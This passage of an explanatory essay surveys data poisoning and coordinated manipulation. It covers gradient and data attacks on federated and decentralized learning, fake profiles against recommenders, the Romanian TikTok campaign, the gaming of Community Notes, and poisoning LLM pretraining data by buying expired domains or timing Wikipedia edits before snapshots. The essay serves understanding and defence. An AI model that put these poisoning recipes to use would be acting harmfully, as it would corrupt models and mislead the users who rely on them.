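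The first sum measures how badly each user's model fits that user's data, $D_n$. The second pulls the users' models and the global model towards each other, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

If a user can steer the global model to a target by sending gradients that settle to a fixed value, the theorem guarantees that some dataset would bring the model as close to that target as the user likes. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, that the step size is constant, and that users who supply enough honest data always end up with the model they prefer, whatever other users do. Farhadkhani and his co-authors prove this last property for linear and logistic regression. The property is desirable because active users might otherwise gain nothing by taking part, but the attack relies on it.

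To build the dataset, the attacker works out which personal model would pull on the global model exactly as hard as the false gradient. If the gradient settles at $g$ and the target is $\rho^*$, that model is

$$\theta = \rho^* - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

The attacker then labels many examples as this model would and submits them. The system learns the model from this data, and the model then shifts the overall result toward what the attacker wants.

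For example, suppose three honest viewers have supplied enough data to fix their personal models at 3, 4 and 4 stars, and $\lambda = 1$. An attacker joins as a fourth user and wants the global prediction to be 1 star. At 1 star, the honest gradients are −4, −6 and −6, so the attacker needs a gradient of +16 to cancel them, and hence a personal model of $1 - 16/2 = -7$. The average of 3, 4, 4 and −7 is 1, as required. But the system doesn't allow a rating of −7 stars, and with the lowest allowed rating the attacker can only bring the prediction down to 3. The equivalence therefore depends on what data the system accepts.

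Whether controlling only data is enough also depends on how much data the system accepts. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single poisoned example is enough, but its input values must grow in proportion to the number of users, $N$, and its label in proportion to $N^2$. If the attacker wants the inputs to look ordinary, the number of examples needed grows like $N^2$. With two billion users, one account would have to submit on the order of $10^{18}$ examples. The attack works because the loss adds up the errors on a user's examples instead of averaging them, so users who submit more data have more influence. Training on a fixed number of examples per user, as YouTube's engineers described in 2016, removes that advantage.

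When there are few users, the attack can require little data. In a test on MNIST, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and an attacker wanted the global model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 artificial images whose brightness values were outside the normal range. Keeping the values within that range required many more images. The false-gradient version of the attack failed when the loss used the plain distance instead of the squared distance, which limits each user's influence on the global model. The equivalence still holds in that case, so poisoned data could not have reached the target either.

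The theorem also extends the limits on defence from the previous section to data poisoning. With $f$ hostile users out of $N$, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than $f/(N-f)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users. The example of ten users who complete the phrase "vaccines are" was already a case of data poisoning, since the fake accounts submitted only ordinary answers.

### Poisoning neural networks

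The theorem doesn't cover whole neural networks, which are not convex. At most, it applies to the last layer, if the developer has already trained the other layers and keeps them fixed. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) therefore tests experimentally whether data alone can ruin a network.

Bouaziz and his co-authors use *gradient inversion*, a method from privacy research in which a spy reconstructs a private image from the gradient it produced. They start instead with a malicious gradient and search for images whose gradient is close to it. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, while the gradient has one for every parameter of the model.

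Researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and added poisoned images to every batch. With ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging, false gradients making up 1% of the batch reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. At the same 1%, poisoned images that imitated the attack from *A Little Is Enough* made training collapse in three runs out of four, while images that imitated two simpler attacks only slowed it slightly. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% hostile gradients, accepted about nine in ten of the images based on *A Little Is Enough*, and accuracy fell drastically when these images made up 5% of the batch.

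Images based on *A Little Is Enough* did much less damage when the model was trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that rescales each update, although false gradients still reduced accuracy to about 10%. The images lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3% at 1% poison and to 62.1% at 20%, but at 20% the model took 22 passes through the data to reach its best instead of 4. A vision transformer, which is closer in design to today's language models, was also vulnerable when trained with Adam, but the attack needed more poison and was much less successful.

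The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters at every step, as well as the update and aggregation rules, and computed new poison each time. A participant in federated learning also receives the current parameters, but someone who runs a social media account or a web page normally does not. The results are therefore more relevant to attacks from phones that take part in federated learning than to attacks through online accounts.

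An attacker may be able to do harm by changing only the labels of existing examples, without inventing images. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study an attacker who, each round, flips the labels that do most to turn the average gradient away from its honest direction. They prove that this choice is the best for that round in logistic regression with plain averaging. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did more harm than flipping the same number of labels at random. A larger pool of examples to choose from also helped the attacker, even with the same number of flips.

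The label attack did almost as much harm as *A Little Is Enough* against the median and the trimmed mean. However, the trimmed mean dropped only 10% of the values at each end, while the corrupted share ranged from 5% to 45%, so most of these tests exceeded what the trimmed mean could be expected to withstand. The attacker could also see the honest gradients, whereas the attacker in the gradient-inversion experiments had to estimate them from similar data.

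### The advantage of reacting during training

A hostile machine keeps one advantage over an attacker who must choose the data in advance, which is that it can respond to what happens during training. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that this can make a model worse on data it has never seen. They measure how much the loss on any example can change when a single honest training example changes. With $f$ hostile nodes out of $n$, poisoned data add an amount of the order of

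$$\frac{f}{n-f}$$

If at least a third of the nodes are hostile, false gradients can add at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

For 40 hostile nodes out of 100, these come to 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants. The gap widens as the hostile share approaches one half.

In the proof, the hostile machines monitor the honest gradients and switch to a completely different false gradient as soon as one honest example changes. An attacker who fixed the poisoned dataset before training could not do this. Bouaziz and El-Kabid's attackers could choose new data or labels every round, which may partly explain why they came closer to matching false gradients.

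The proof covers convex losses and one aggregation rule, which averages the $n - f$ gradients that agree best. When less than a third of the nodes are hostile, nobody knows whether the gap is more than a constant factor. In simulations with 15 nodes, false gradients did more harm than the worst possible poisoned data, even when few nodes were hostile.

### How many phones an attacker can hold

The strongest practical objection to this literature is that it assumes attackers control unrealistically many devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading attacks assume control of up to a quarter of the devices. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict words by federated learning and has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be about 250 million phones.

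The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices. They put the limit at 0.01% for sending false updates, which is harder because the attacker has to break into each phone's software. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones or compromise a popular app, but would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the real app changed. Anyone who controlled that many phones so fully could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud.

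They tested their own improved attacks at these levels, with a server that used plain averaging. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

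Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems generous for a system that can lose ten percentage points of accuracy to attacks from one device in 10,000, especially as they elsewhere call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant. Their evidence for simple defences is much better. With robust rules or a cap on the length of each update, attacks from 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

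These results are consistent with the proof that one node can control an average, because a node can only control the rounds it takes part in. If the server picks 50 devices per round and 0.01% of all devices are hostile, a hostile one takes part in about one round in 200. The rounds without hostile devices can repair some of the damage.

Farhadkhani and his co-authors replied to this critique, saying that their equivalence makes gradient attacks realistic. This answers part of the objection, because an attacker who can get the same result with data doesn't have to break into any phones. But the attacker in their MNIST test was one of only 11 users and supplied about 3% of the images, or roughly 30 times the proposed limit. The lowest share in the gradient-inversion experiments was 1%, ten times the limit. Later work has begun to take the criticism into account. *BadSampler* (2024), for example,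 presents a poisoning attack designed for deployed federated learning and keeps to the proposed limits in its experiments.

A better reply is that the critique deals only with attacks on overall accuracy. An attacker who controls 0.1% of a billion phones controls a million. If the attacker enters the same false phrase about an obscure subject on all of them, they may well outnumber the phones of honest users who ever mention that subject. The model's average accuracy would hardly change, and a cap on each phone's contribution would not prevent the attack.

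The cost may also not deter every attacker. At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million, and a government could afford that plus a team of engineers. A government that wants to spread propaganda may not care that bank fraud pays better. The limits also hold only if the service already keeps out fake participants, so they don't apply to platforms where one person can open many accounts without buying a phone for each.

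### Language models trained on strangers' computers

A group can also train a language model by pooling computers that belong to volunteers or paid strangers across the internet. Controlling a machine is less of an obstacle for attackers here because participants run the software on their own computers and can send false gradients without hacking anything. There may also be far fewer participants than there are phones running Gboard, which would give each attacker a larger share of the total, such as 1% if 100 people take part.

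The coordinator can check a contribution by repeating the computation, provided it knows which data the machine used. Repeating every computation would defeat the purpose of sharing the work, but checking a random sample takes less computation. If the coordinator checks 1% of contributions, an attacker who sends 100 false ones has a 63% chance of being caught, but an attacker who needs only one false gradient has a 1% chance. Random checks therefore work best alongside a cap that prevents any single gradient from doing much harm. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the coordinator has to tolerate small mismatches. An attacker who makes many small shifts, as in *A Little Is Enough*, could try to keep them within that tolerance.

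Boudou and his co-authors recommend a cryptographic alternative, *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a machine prove that it computed its update from a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. The machine can no longer invent gradients or change its data in response to what it sees. But the proof doesn't show that the data are true, so the coordinator still needs a robust rule to deal with poisoned data.

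Checking gradients may not be enough when a model is too large for one volunteer's machine and is split so that each machine holds only a few layers. An attacker can then falsify the outputs that machines send each other, as in the experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues. Their defence relied on trusted monitors, which a project made up entirely of strangers would not have.

### Networks without a server

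Some systems have no server. In *gossip learning*, each node trains its own model and sends copies to a few others, which mix them into their own models. An honest node that mixes in a poisoned model passes some of the poison on. No node sees every contribution, and a hostile node can send a different model to each neighbour, as the traitorous commander sent different orders to each lieutenant.

Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 vehicles that learned to recognise malicious safety messages. The vehicles averaged 68.1% accuracy when they trained alone and 80.0% when they shared models with vehicles in range. The researchers then flipped every training label on some of the vehicles, choosing those that had learned best on their own. Average accuracy fell to 73.8% with 25 poisoned vehicles and to 66.2% with 47,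 slightly worse than when the vehicles trained alone without an attack. With 70 poisoned vehicles, it was 53.1%, little better than chance. The errors spread over several hops to vehicles that had no direct contact with a poisoned one.

The attacker's position in the network can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, simulated networks in which 30% of the nodes tried to plant a backdoor through poisoned data alone. The backdoor was meant to make models classify any image of a digit as 0 if it contained a small pattern. In a network where a few hubs had most of the connections, placing the hostile nodes at the hubs instead of at random raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 48 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy on normal images by 38 points, which would make the attack easier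 to notice. In a network with more even connections, their position changed the success rate by only about one point.

The backdoor spread easily when nodes sent their whole model at once. When they sent it in many small pieces, the backdoor usually worked on only 10–20% of the marked images, at least with randomly placed attackers and fairly even connections. That rate was still 10 to 20 times the error rate without an attack.

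The work closest to online information is on search. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, simulated a search engine with no central operator. Each of 100 users trains a ranking model on their own clicks and sends it to seven random users after every search. The simulation scores ranking quality from 0 to 1, where 1 means the top ten results are in the best possible order.

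With 20 hostile users and no defence, quality fell to 0.09 after 30,000 searches, compared with 0.42 if users could reject every hostile model. Users who never shared their models reached 0.33. The attackers manipulated only their data, training their models on simulated clicks that favoured irrelevant results. In all 12 combinations of dataset and user behaviour, these false clicks harmed undefended users more than either of the 2019 gradient attacks. These results aren't evidence that data poisoning is stronger in general, because the version of *A Little Is Enough* in this simulation amounted to little more than random noise.

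Robust averaging is difficult here because each user receives so few models. If a user collects seven models before combining them, and a fifth of all users are hostile, about one batch in 30 has a hostile majority. The paper's own defence, RankGuard, looks at each model separately and tests it on the user's past searches. For each search, it calculates how much better the new model explains the user's clicks than the current one does, allowing for people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top. If the average improvement over $Q$ searches is $\bar{X}$ and its standard deviation is $s$, the new model gets the weight

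$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{Q}\,\frac{\bar{X}}{s}$$

and the old one gets $1 - \alpha$. With 100 past searches, an average improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation gives the new model a weight of 98%. If the new model is worse by the same amount, its weight is 2%.

The table shows ranking quality on one of the four datasets, with simulated users who click on every relevant result.

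| Defence | False clicks | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner-product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| RankGuard | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

RankGuard performed best in most of the settings that Gregoriadis and colleagues tested, but on one dataset with very noisy clicks it did much worse than the trimmed mean against false clicks. An attacker who knew a user's whole search history could defeat it and leave that user worse off than without any sharing. Testing each new model on a random fifth of the history prevented this once users had made roughly 80 to 150 searches. The simulation did not include attackers who join under many identities.

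RankGuard gets around the limit from the previous section by giving each user a trusted reference, their own clicks. But clicks record what a person chose, whether or not it was true, so someone who often clicks on false stories about vaccines will tend to accept models that rank such stories highly. And if a user has never searched for vaccines, none of their clicks can directly expose a model poisoned only on that subject.

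## Fake and coordinated accounts in feeds, rankings and crowd ratings

Commercial platforms have to cope with attackers who join under many identities, because almost anyone can open an account and use it to watch, like or rate things, which can affect what other people see. The search engine that Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated did not face such attackers.

### How a few profiles change a prediction

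Many recommenders learn from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The entries may be star ratings, but often they record behaviour, such as clicks, likes or watch time. Most entries are empty because nobody has time to see most items, and the recommender has to predict the missing values. In this small example, 1 means the viewer watched the video to the end, 0 means the viewer skipped it, and a question mark means the viewer has not come across it.

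| Viewer | Cooking 1 | Cooking 2 | Football | Miracle cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |

In *matrix factorisation*, the vector method mentioned earlier, each user $u$ has a vector $p_u$, each item $i$ has a vector $q_i$, and the predicted entry is their inner product, $p_u \cdot q_i$. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

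$$\sum (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|q_i\|^2\right)$$

where the first sum covers the known entries $r_{ui}$ and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on long vectors. Without the penalty, vectors of two numbers fit this table perfectly. Ana, Ben and the cooking videos get (1, 0), Carla, Dan and the football video get (0, 1), and the miracle cure gets (0, 0). Ana's predicted score for the miracle cure is therefore 0.

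Suppose an attacker opens three accounts that watch both cooking videos and the miracle cure to the end and skip the football. Apart from the miracle cure, their choices match Ana's and Ben's, so suppose they also get the vector (1, 0). If all the viewers' vectors stay fixed, the best first number in the miracle cure's vector is the average of the four cooking fans' responses to it, which were 0, 1, 1 and 1. Ana's predicted score for the video rises to 0.75, while Dan's stays at 0. Capping each account's weight would not prevent this, because no fake account was more active than Ben.

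The same three accounts would have almost no effect on a well-known video. If 300 cooking fans had already skipped it, the fake accounts would raise Ana's score only to 0.01. The effect depends on the ratio of fake accounts to honest viewers who have similar tastes and have seen the video, which can be very different from the fake accounts' share of the whole platform.

### Experiments with fake profiles

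Researchers usually measure success by the share of real users who get the attacker's item among their top recommendations. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) added fake profiles equal to 5% of the users in data from the music site Last.fm, which got unpopular items recommended to about 52.6 times more people. The attacker in that test knew every rating and the neural network's design, but the attack did not require full knowledge. With film ratings from the MovieLens site, an attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings got a random film recommended to 0.92% of users, compared with 0.99% for one who knew them all.

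On a platform with a billion users, 5% would be 50 million fake accounts. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore designed an attack meant to work with 0.1% or less. Their fake profiles pair the target item with a second item that is easier to promote to the people the attacker wants to reach. Once the recommender has learned to associate the two, it starts to recommend the target as well. The table gives the results for one type of recommender with 0.1% fake profiles.

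| Dataset | Fake profiles | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon art supplies | 9 | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam video games | 15 | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 6.51% |

The effects are small, although it is striking that ten profiles can have any. All the percentages for books are multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests a test group of about 1,050 people. If so, the best result amounts to 12 people. With films, an older attack sometimes lowered the target's exposure by about half a percentage point, so part of the rise measured for films may be due to chance.

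*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that real attackers usually know little about a system's design or training data. Mao and his co-authors assume that the attacker doesn't know the recommender's design but can get some data from the same platform or a similar one, and practises on a substitute model. For the results in the table, the substitute was the same kind of model as the target. When the target was a different kind of model, exposure for art supplies rose only to 0.11%. The researchers did not test the attack against a platform's full defences, which would include bot detection and limits on registration.

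The most realistic test used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) retrained a public version of the model on a million Spotify playlists and tested how much fans could promote a new song by adding it to their existing playlists. When about 245 of the training playlists (0.025%) included the song in a carefully chosen position, the model recommended it for up to 25 times that share of listeners' playlists, which is still only about 0.6%. Position made most of the difference, since a similar number of fans who inserted the song at random had no effect.

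The fans needed to know how popular other songs were, but nothing about the model's parameters. A group with 0.1% of the playlists kept about half of the effect when it estimated popularity from public 2024 play counts, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed, so the company would have had little reason to notice.

These results support the premise that a small minority can change what others see, at least for obscure items, but not that a handful of accounts can dominate a large platform. If the required share stayed at 0.05%, an attacker on El Mhamdi's platform with two billion accounts would need a million accounts instead of 20.

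### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Four weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1%. He had declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which had nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

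Romania's intelligence services alleged that nearly 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but had done very little until 11 November. The services also suggested that a foreign state was involved. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, repeats the 25,000 figure. But the report doesn't independently confirm it, because it relies mainly on other people's analyses, including the declassified Romanian documents.

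The evidence about how the campaign worked is firmer. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave supporters videos to post and told them which hashtags to use in comments on popular posts, including those of rival candidates. More than 100 influencers, with a combined following of over 8 million, also accepted money to describe the qualities of an ideal president. The usual rate was about €78 for an influencer with 20,000 followers. The instructions did not name a candidate, and according to VIGINUM the influencers did not realise whom they were helping. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments on their posts with Georgescu's name.

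TikTok's account of events changed. At first it reported no evidence of a covert influence operation around the election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*. ABC News' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers* reports that the company then told lawmakers about some small networks, including one with 1,781 followers that backed Georgescu and others that backed his rivals. TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had mass-posted comments promoting the nationalist party AUR and Georgescu. It said Georgescu benefited less than AUR. Because TikTok acted against this network only after the first round, the number of accounts doesn't show how much they affected feeds before the vote.

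TikTok has nevertheless rejected the original allegation. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* quotes it as telling the authorities that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the alleged network of 25,000 accounts. The quotation comes from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report that accuses the European Commission of a decade-long censorship campaign. TikTok's two statements are compatible if the network it found was not the one the intelligence services described.

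Investigators have since said more about money than about accounts. Romanian prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery. He had given at least $381,000 to pro-Georgescu influencers through TikTok's donation system. Prosecutors also charged Georgescu with six offences, but VSquare reports that none concerned the TikTok campaign. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok in December 2024 and had not finished it by late January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

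In November 2026 AUR published a report on the annulment, and the presidency dismissed the report as adding nothing to the legal debate (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*). President Nicușor Dan then said that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for annulling the vote (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). On 3 December he said that Georgescu had ties to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, and promised a report with the details (24 Канал, 2026, *Російський слід у виборах Румунії*).

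The coordination and the payments are well documented, but the size of the fake network and who directed it remain in dispute. No one knows how many votes the campaign changed, and VIGINUM accepts that heavy exposure online is not enough to explain why people voted for Georgescu.

### Gaming a signal without changing a model

The Romanian campaign may not have been poisoning in the strict sense. Suppose a feed ranks each video by

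$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{predicted watch time} + w_2 \times \text{recent comments}$$

where training has set $w_1$ and $w_2$. Accounts that flood a video with comments raise its score without changing either parameter. If the platform deletes the comments, the score drops back at once. Had the platform trained on the comments, their effect on the parameters could outlast them.

VIGINUM describes something close to the first case, in which masses of comments with the same name and keywords created an apparent trend that TikTok then recommended more widely. No public evidence shows whether TikTok's parameters changed. They may well have changed indirectly, because real people watched the videos they were shown as a result of the trend, and a recommender can learn from what people watch.

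The robust aggregation rules from earlier sections would not have prevented either effect. They combine gradients, so they don't apply to a count of comments, and the real viewers were honest nodes. A platform can protect the count by ignoring comments from suspicious accounts, but it first has to identify those accounts.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, has a system that is designed to resist coordinated voting. In Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm, and TikTok and Google have similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful", and the system models the rating that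 user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale that usually runs from political left to right. The system learns all of these from past ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support that shared politics can't explain, and a note normally needs an $i_n$ above 0.4 to appear.

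Suppose 90 raters at position −1 call a note helpful, and 10 raters at position +1 call it unhelpful. A simple vote would give it 90%. The model instead fits a straight line through the ratings, which here runs from 1 at position −1 down to 0 at position +1, and takes its height at position 0, which is 0.5. If $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone, subtracting it leaves $i_n$ at 0.3, and the note stays hidden. Another 900 supporters at −1 would make no difference, ignoring a small penalty that the real system adds on large values.

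An attacker can also exploit this. Suppose three fake accounts at position +1 rate the note helpful. The average rating on that side rises from 0 to 3/13, or 0.23, the height in the middle becomes 0.615, and $i_n$ rises to 0.415. These three accounts succeed, although 900 failed before, because they seem to come from the other side.

An account's position depends only on its past ratings, so an attacker can choose it. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, and the accounts ended up at positions between −0.4 and +0.4. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten ratings from accounts in that range were enough for 7.0% of the notes of below-median quality. This rose to 10.7% if the accounts could reach any position between −1 and +1. None of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful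 were this easy to promote. Manipulating one note would cost an estimated $30.50, almost all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each, because X requires a verified phone.

These figures are for the core calculation without X's other safeguards, such as checks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and are based on the assumption that honest users don't respond. In response to the attack, X now recalculates each score using only ratings it requested, and can block a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to around $3,000. The evidence for this defence comes partly from X, since four of the seven authors work on Community Notes and a fifth was an intern there.

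An attacker may prefer to hide a true note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 12% of the raters marked down every helpful note, only unhelpful notes appeared. X's code discards raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but above 12% the hostile raters began to determine those verdicts. Coordinated groups making up 5–20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. That is a large share for an attacker to reach, but hostile raters need not be fake accounts, because partisans may join to suppress notes.

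Requiring broad agreement also left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the same simulations when all the raters were honest. On X, only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 ever appeared, after an average delay of 26 hours. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). That should get corrections out sooner, but Selvam and his co-authors found that notes with fewer ratings tend to be easier to manipulate. The method also has no theorem like Krum's that specifies how many hostile raters it can withstand.

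### How many fake accounts there are

TikTok reported removing over 66,000 fake accounts in Romania between September and November 2024 and preventing the creation of 216,000 more. In the second half of December, it removed another 59,000 and blocked 116,000 (TikTok, 2024). Removals per day had risen about fivefold, which could mean that more fake accounts were active after the annulment or that TikTok was looking harder.

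Removal figures don't show how many fake accounts remain. To estimate that, a platform would have to investigate a random sample of active accounts. Some fake accounts do escape detection for a while. TikTok uncovered the network of 27,217 accounts only after the first round. Before the repeat election in May 2025, outside researchers found 323 more accounts that impersonated candidates or parties, as Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a detector mistook about 30% of their fake profiles for real users.

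The Romanian network equalled about 0.3% of TikTok's users in the country, three times the highest share that Mao and his co-authors allowed in their experiments. Even at $3 per account per month, maintaining it would cost about $82,000 a month, far less than Peșchir gave to influencers. This supports the premise that attackers can get enough nodes cheaply, at least in a medium-sized country. AI agents that run accounts automatically could also reduce the labour.

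### Proof that an account belongs to one person

A platform could require *proof of personhood*, evidence that each account belongs to a different person. It might check official documents, scan faces or irises, or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. One person could then no longer pose as thousands, and the theorems' limits on Byzantine nodes would apply to people instead of accounts.

Linking accounts to identities threatens privacy, and a database of those links would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers if it leaked or a government demanded it. Cryptography can reduce this risk by letting people prove they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are. But somebody still has to issue the credentials, and people without documents or a suitable phone may be unable to get one. Selvam and colleagues similarly argue that stricter checks on Community Notes raters would exclude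 legitimate contributors.

Proof of personhood would also have missed much of the Romanian campaign, because the influencers and many of the volunteers on Telegram and Discord were real people. Someone willing to promote a message for €78 might also rent out a verified account.

### Giving experts more weight

In 2019, El Mhamdi suggested giving recognised experts more weight on their own subjects. If each of 50 doctors counted as much as 100 ordinary users, together they could outvote 4,999 fake accounts on a question about vaccines. An attacker would then have a strong reason to steal a doctor's password, because that doctor's account would count as much as 100 ordinary ones.

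Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the American Psychiatric Association's main manual, which listed homosexuality as a mental illness up to the 1980s, as an example of how badly official expertise can go wrong. A system that gave psychiatrists extra weight at the time could have let them outweigh the people who were right. The choice is also politically contested. The House Judiciary Committee report treats a TikTok rule against misrepresenting authoritative information as censorship. Community Notes avoids choosing experts by relying on agreement between political opponents, but such agreement doesn't guarantee truth, especially on technical questions that neither side understands.

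### Tournesol's bounded voting rights

Tournesol is a non-profit website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which ones more people should see. Hoang, who proved the theorem about poisoning large models, belongs to the association behind it. The site turns each contributor's comparisons into scores and combines them using a modified median, which limits the influence of any one person. In simplified form, a video's overall score is the $z$ that minimises

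$$\frac{W}{2}z^2 + \sum_n w_n\,|z - s_n|$$

where $s_n$ is contributor $n$'s score for the video and $w_n$ is that contributor's voting right. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and adding one contributor can move it by at most $w_n/W$.

If $W = 10$, every voting right is 1, and the four cooking fans from the first table score the miracle cure 0, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 0.2, compared with 0.75 in the recommender. But a good video with few supporters also scores low. Four honest people who all gave it 1 would raise it only to 0.4.

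Limiting each account's influence does not stop an attacker who has thousands of accounts, so Tournesol also limits the combined voting rights of contributors it can't verify. To verify contributors, it relies on email addresses from trusted organisations and on contributors who vouch for each other. This is less intrusive than an iris scan, but it may require people to reveal where they work or study. People who have no such address and know nobody on the site have less influence, and somebody at Tournesol has to decide which organisations to trust.

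## Web pages as nodes: poisoning the training data of language models

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it copied from the web. Every page in that text is a node. Anyone can publish a page, and many sites also let visitors add text to pages they don't own.

A false page has to get through several steps before it affects a model. Somebody has to publish it, and a crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, has to visit while it is still online. The text must then pass the filters that developers use to remove spam and other low-quality pages. Finally, it has to change the model's behaviour despite all the other pages in the training data, and the change has to survive the later training that turns the raw model into a chatbot.

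### Expired domains and timed edits

In hundreds of papers on poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker's data were already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get them there.

The first attack works against large collections of captioned images. Storage costs and copyright often prevent publishers from distributing the images themselves, so they distribute a list of web addresses and each user downloads the images. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

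The researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten such lists and counted the requests the domains received, without supplying any images. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

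The second way to poison training data is to edit Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Pages were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to appear shortly before a page's turn. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but used past snapshots and records of how quickly editors had undone changes to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would prevent anyone from poisoning that many articles, but they might not stop someone targeting only a few.

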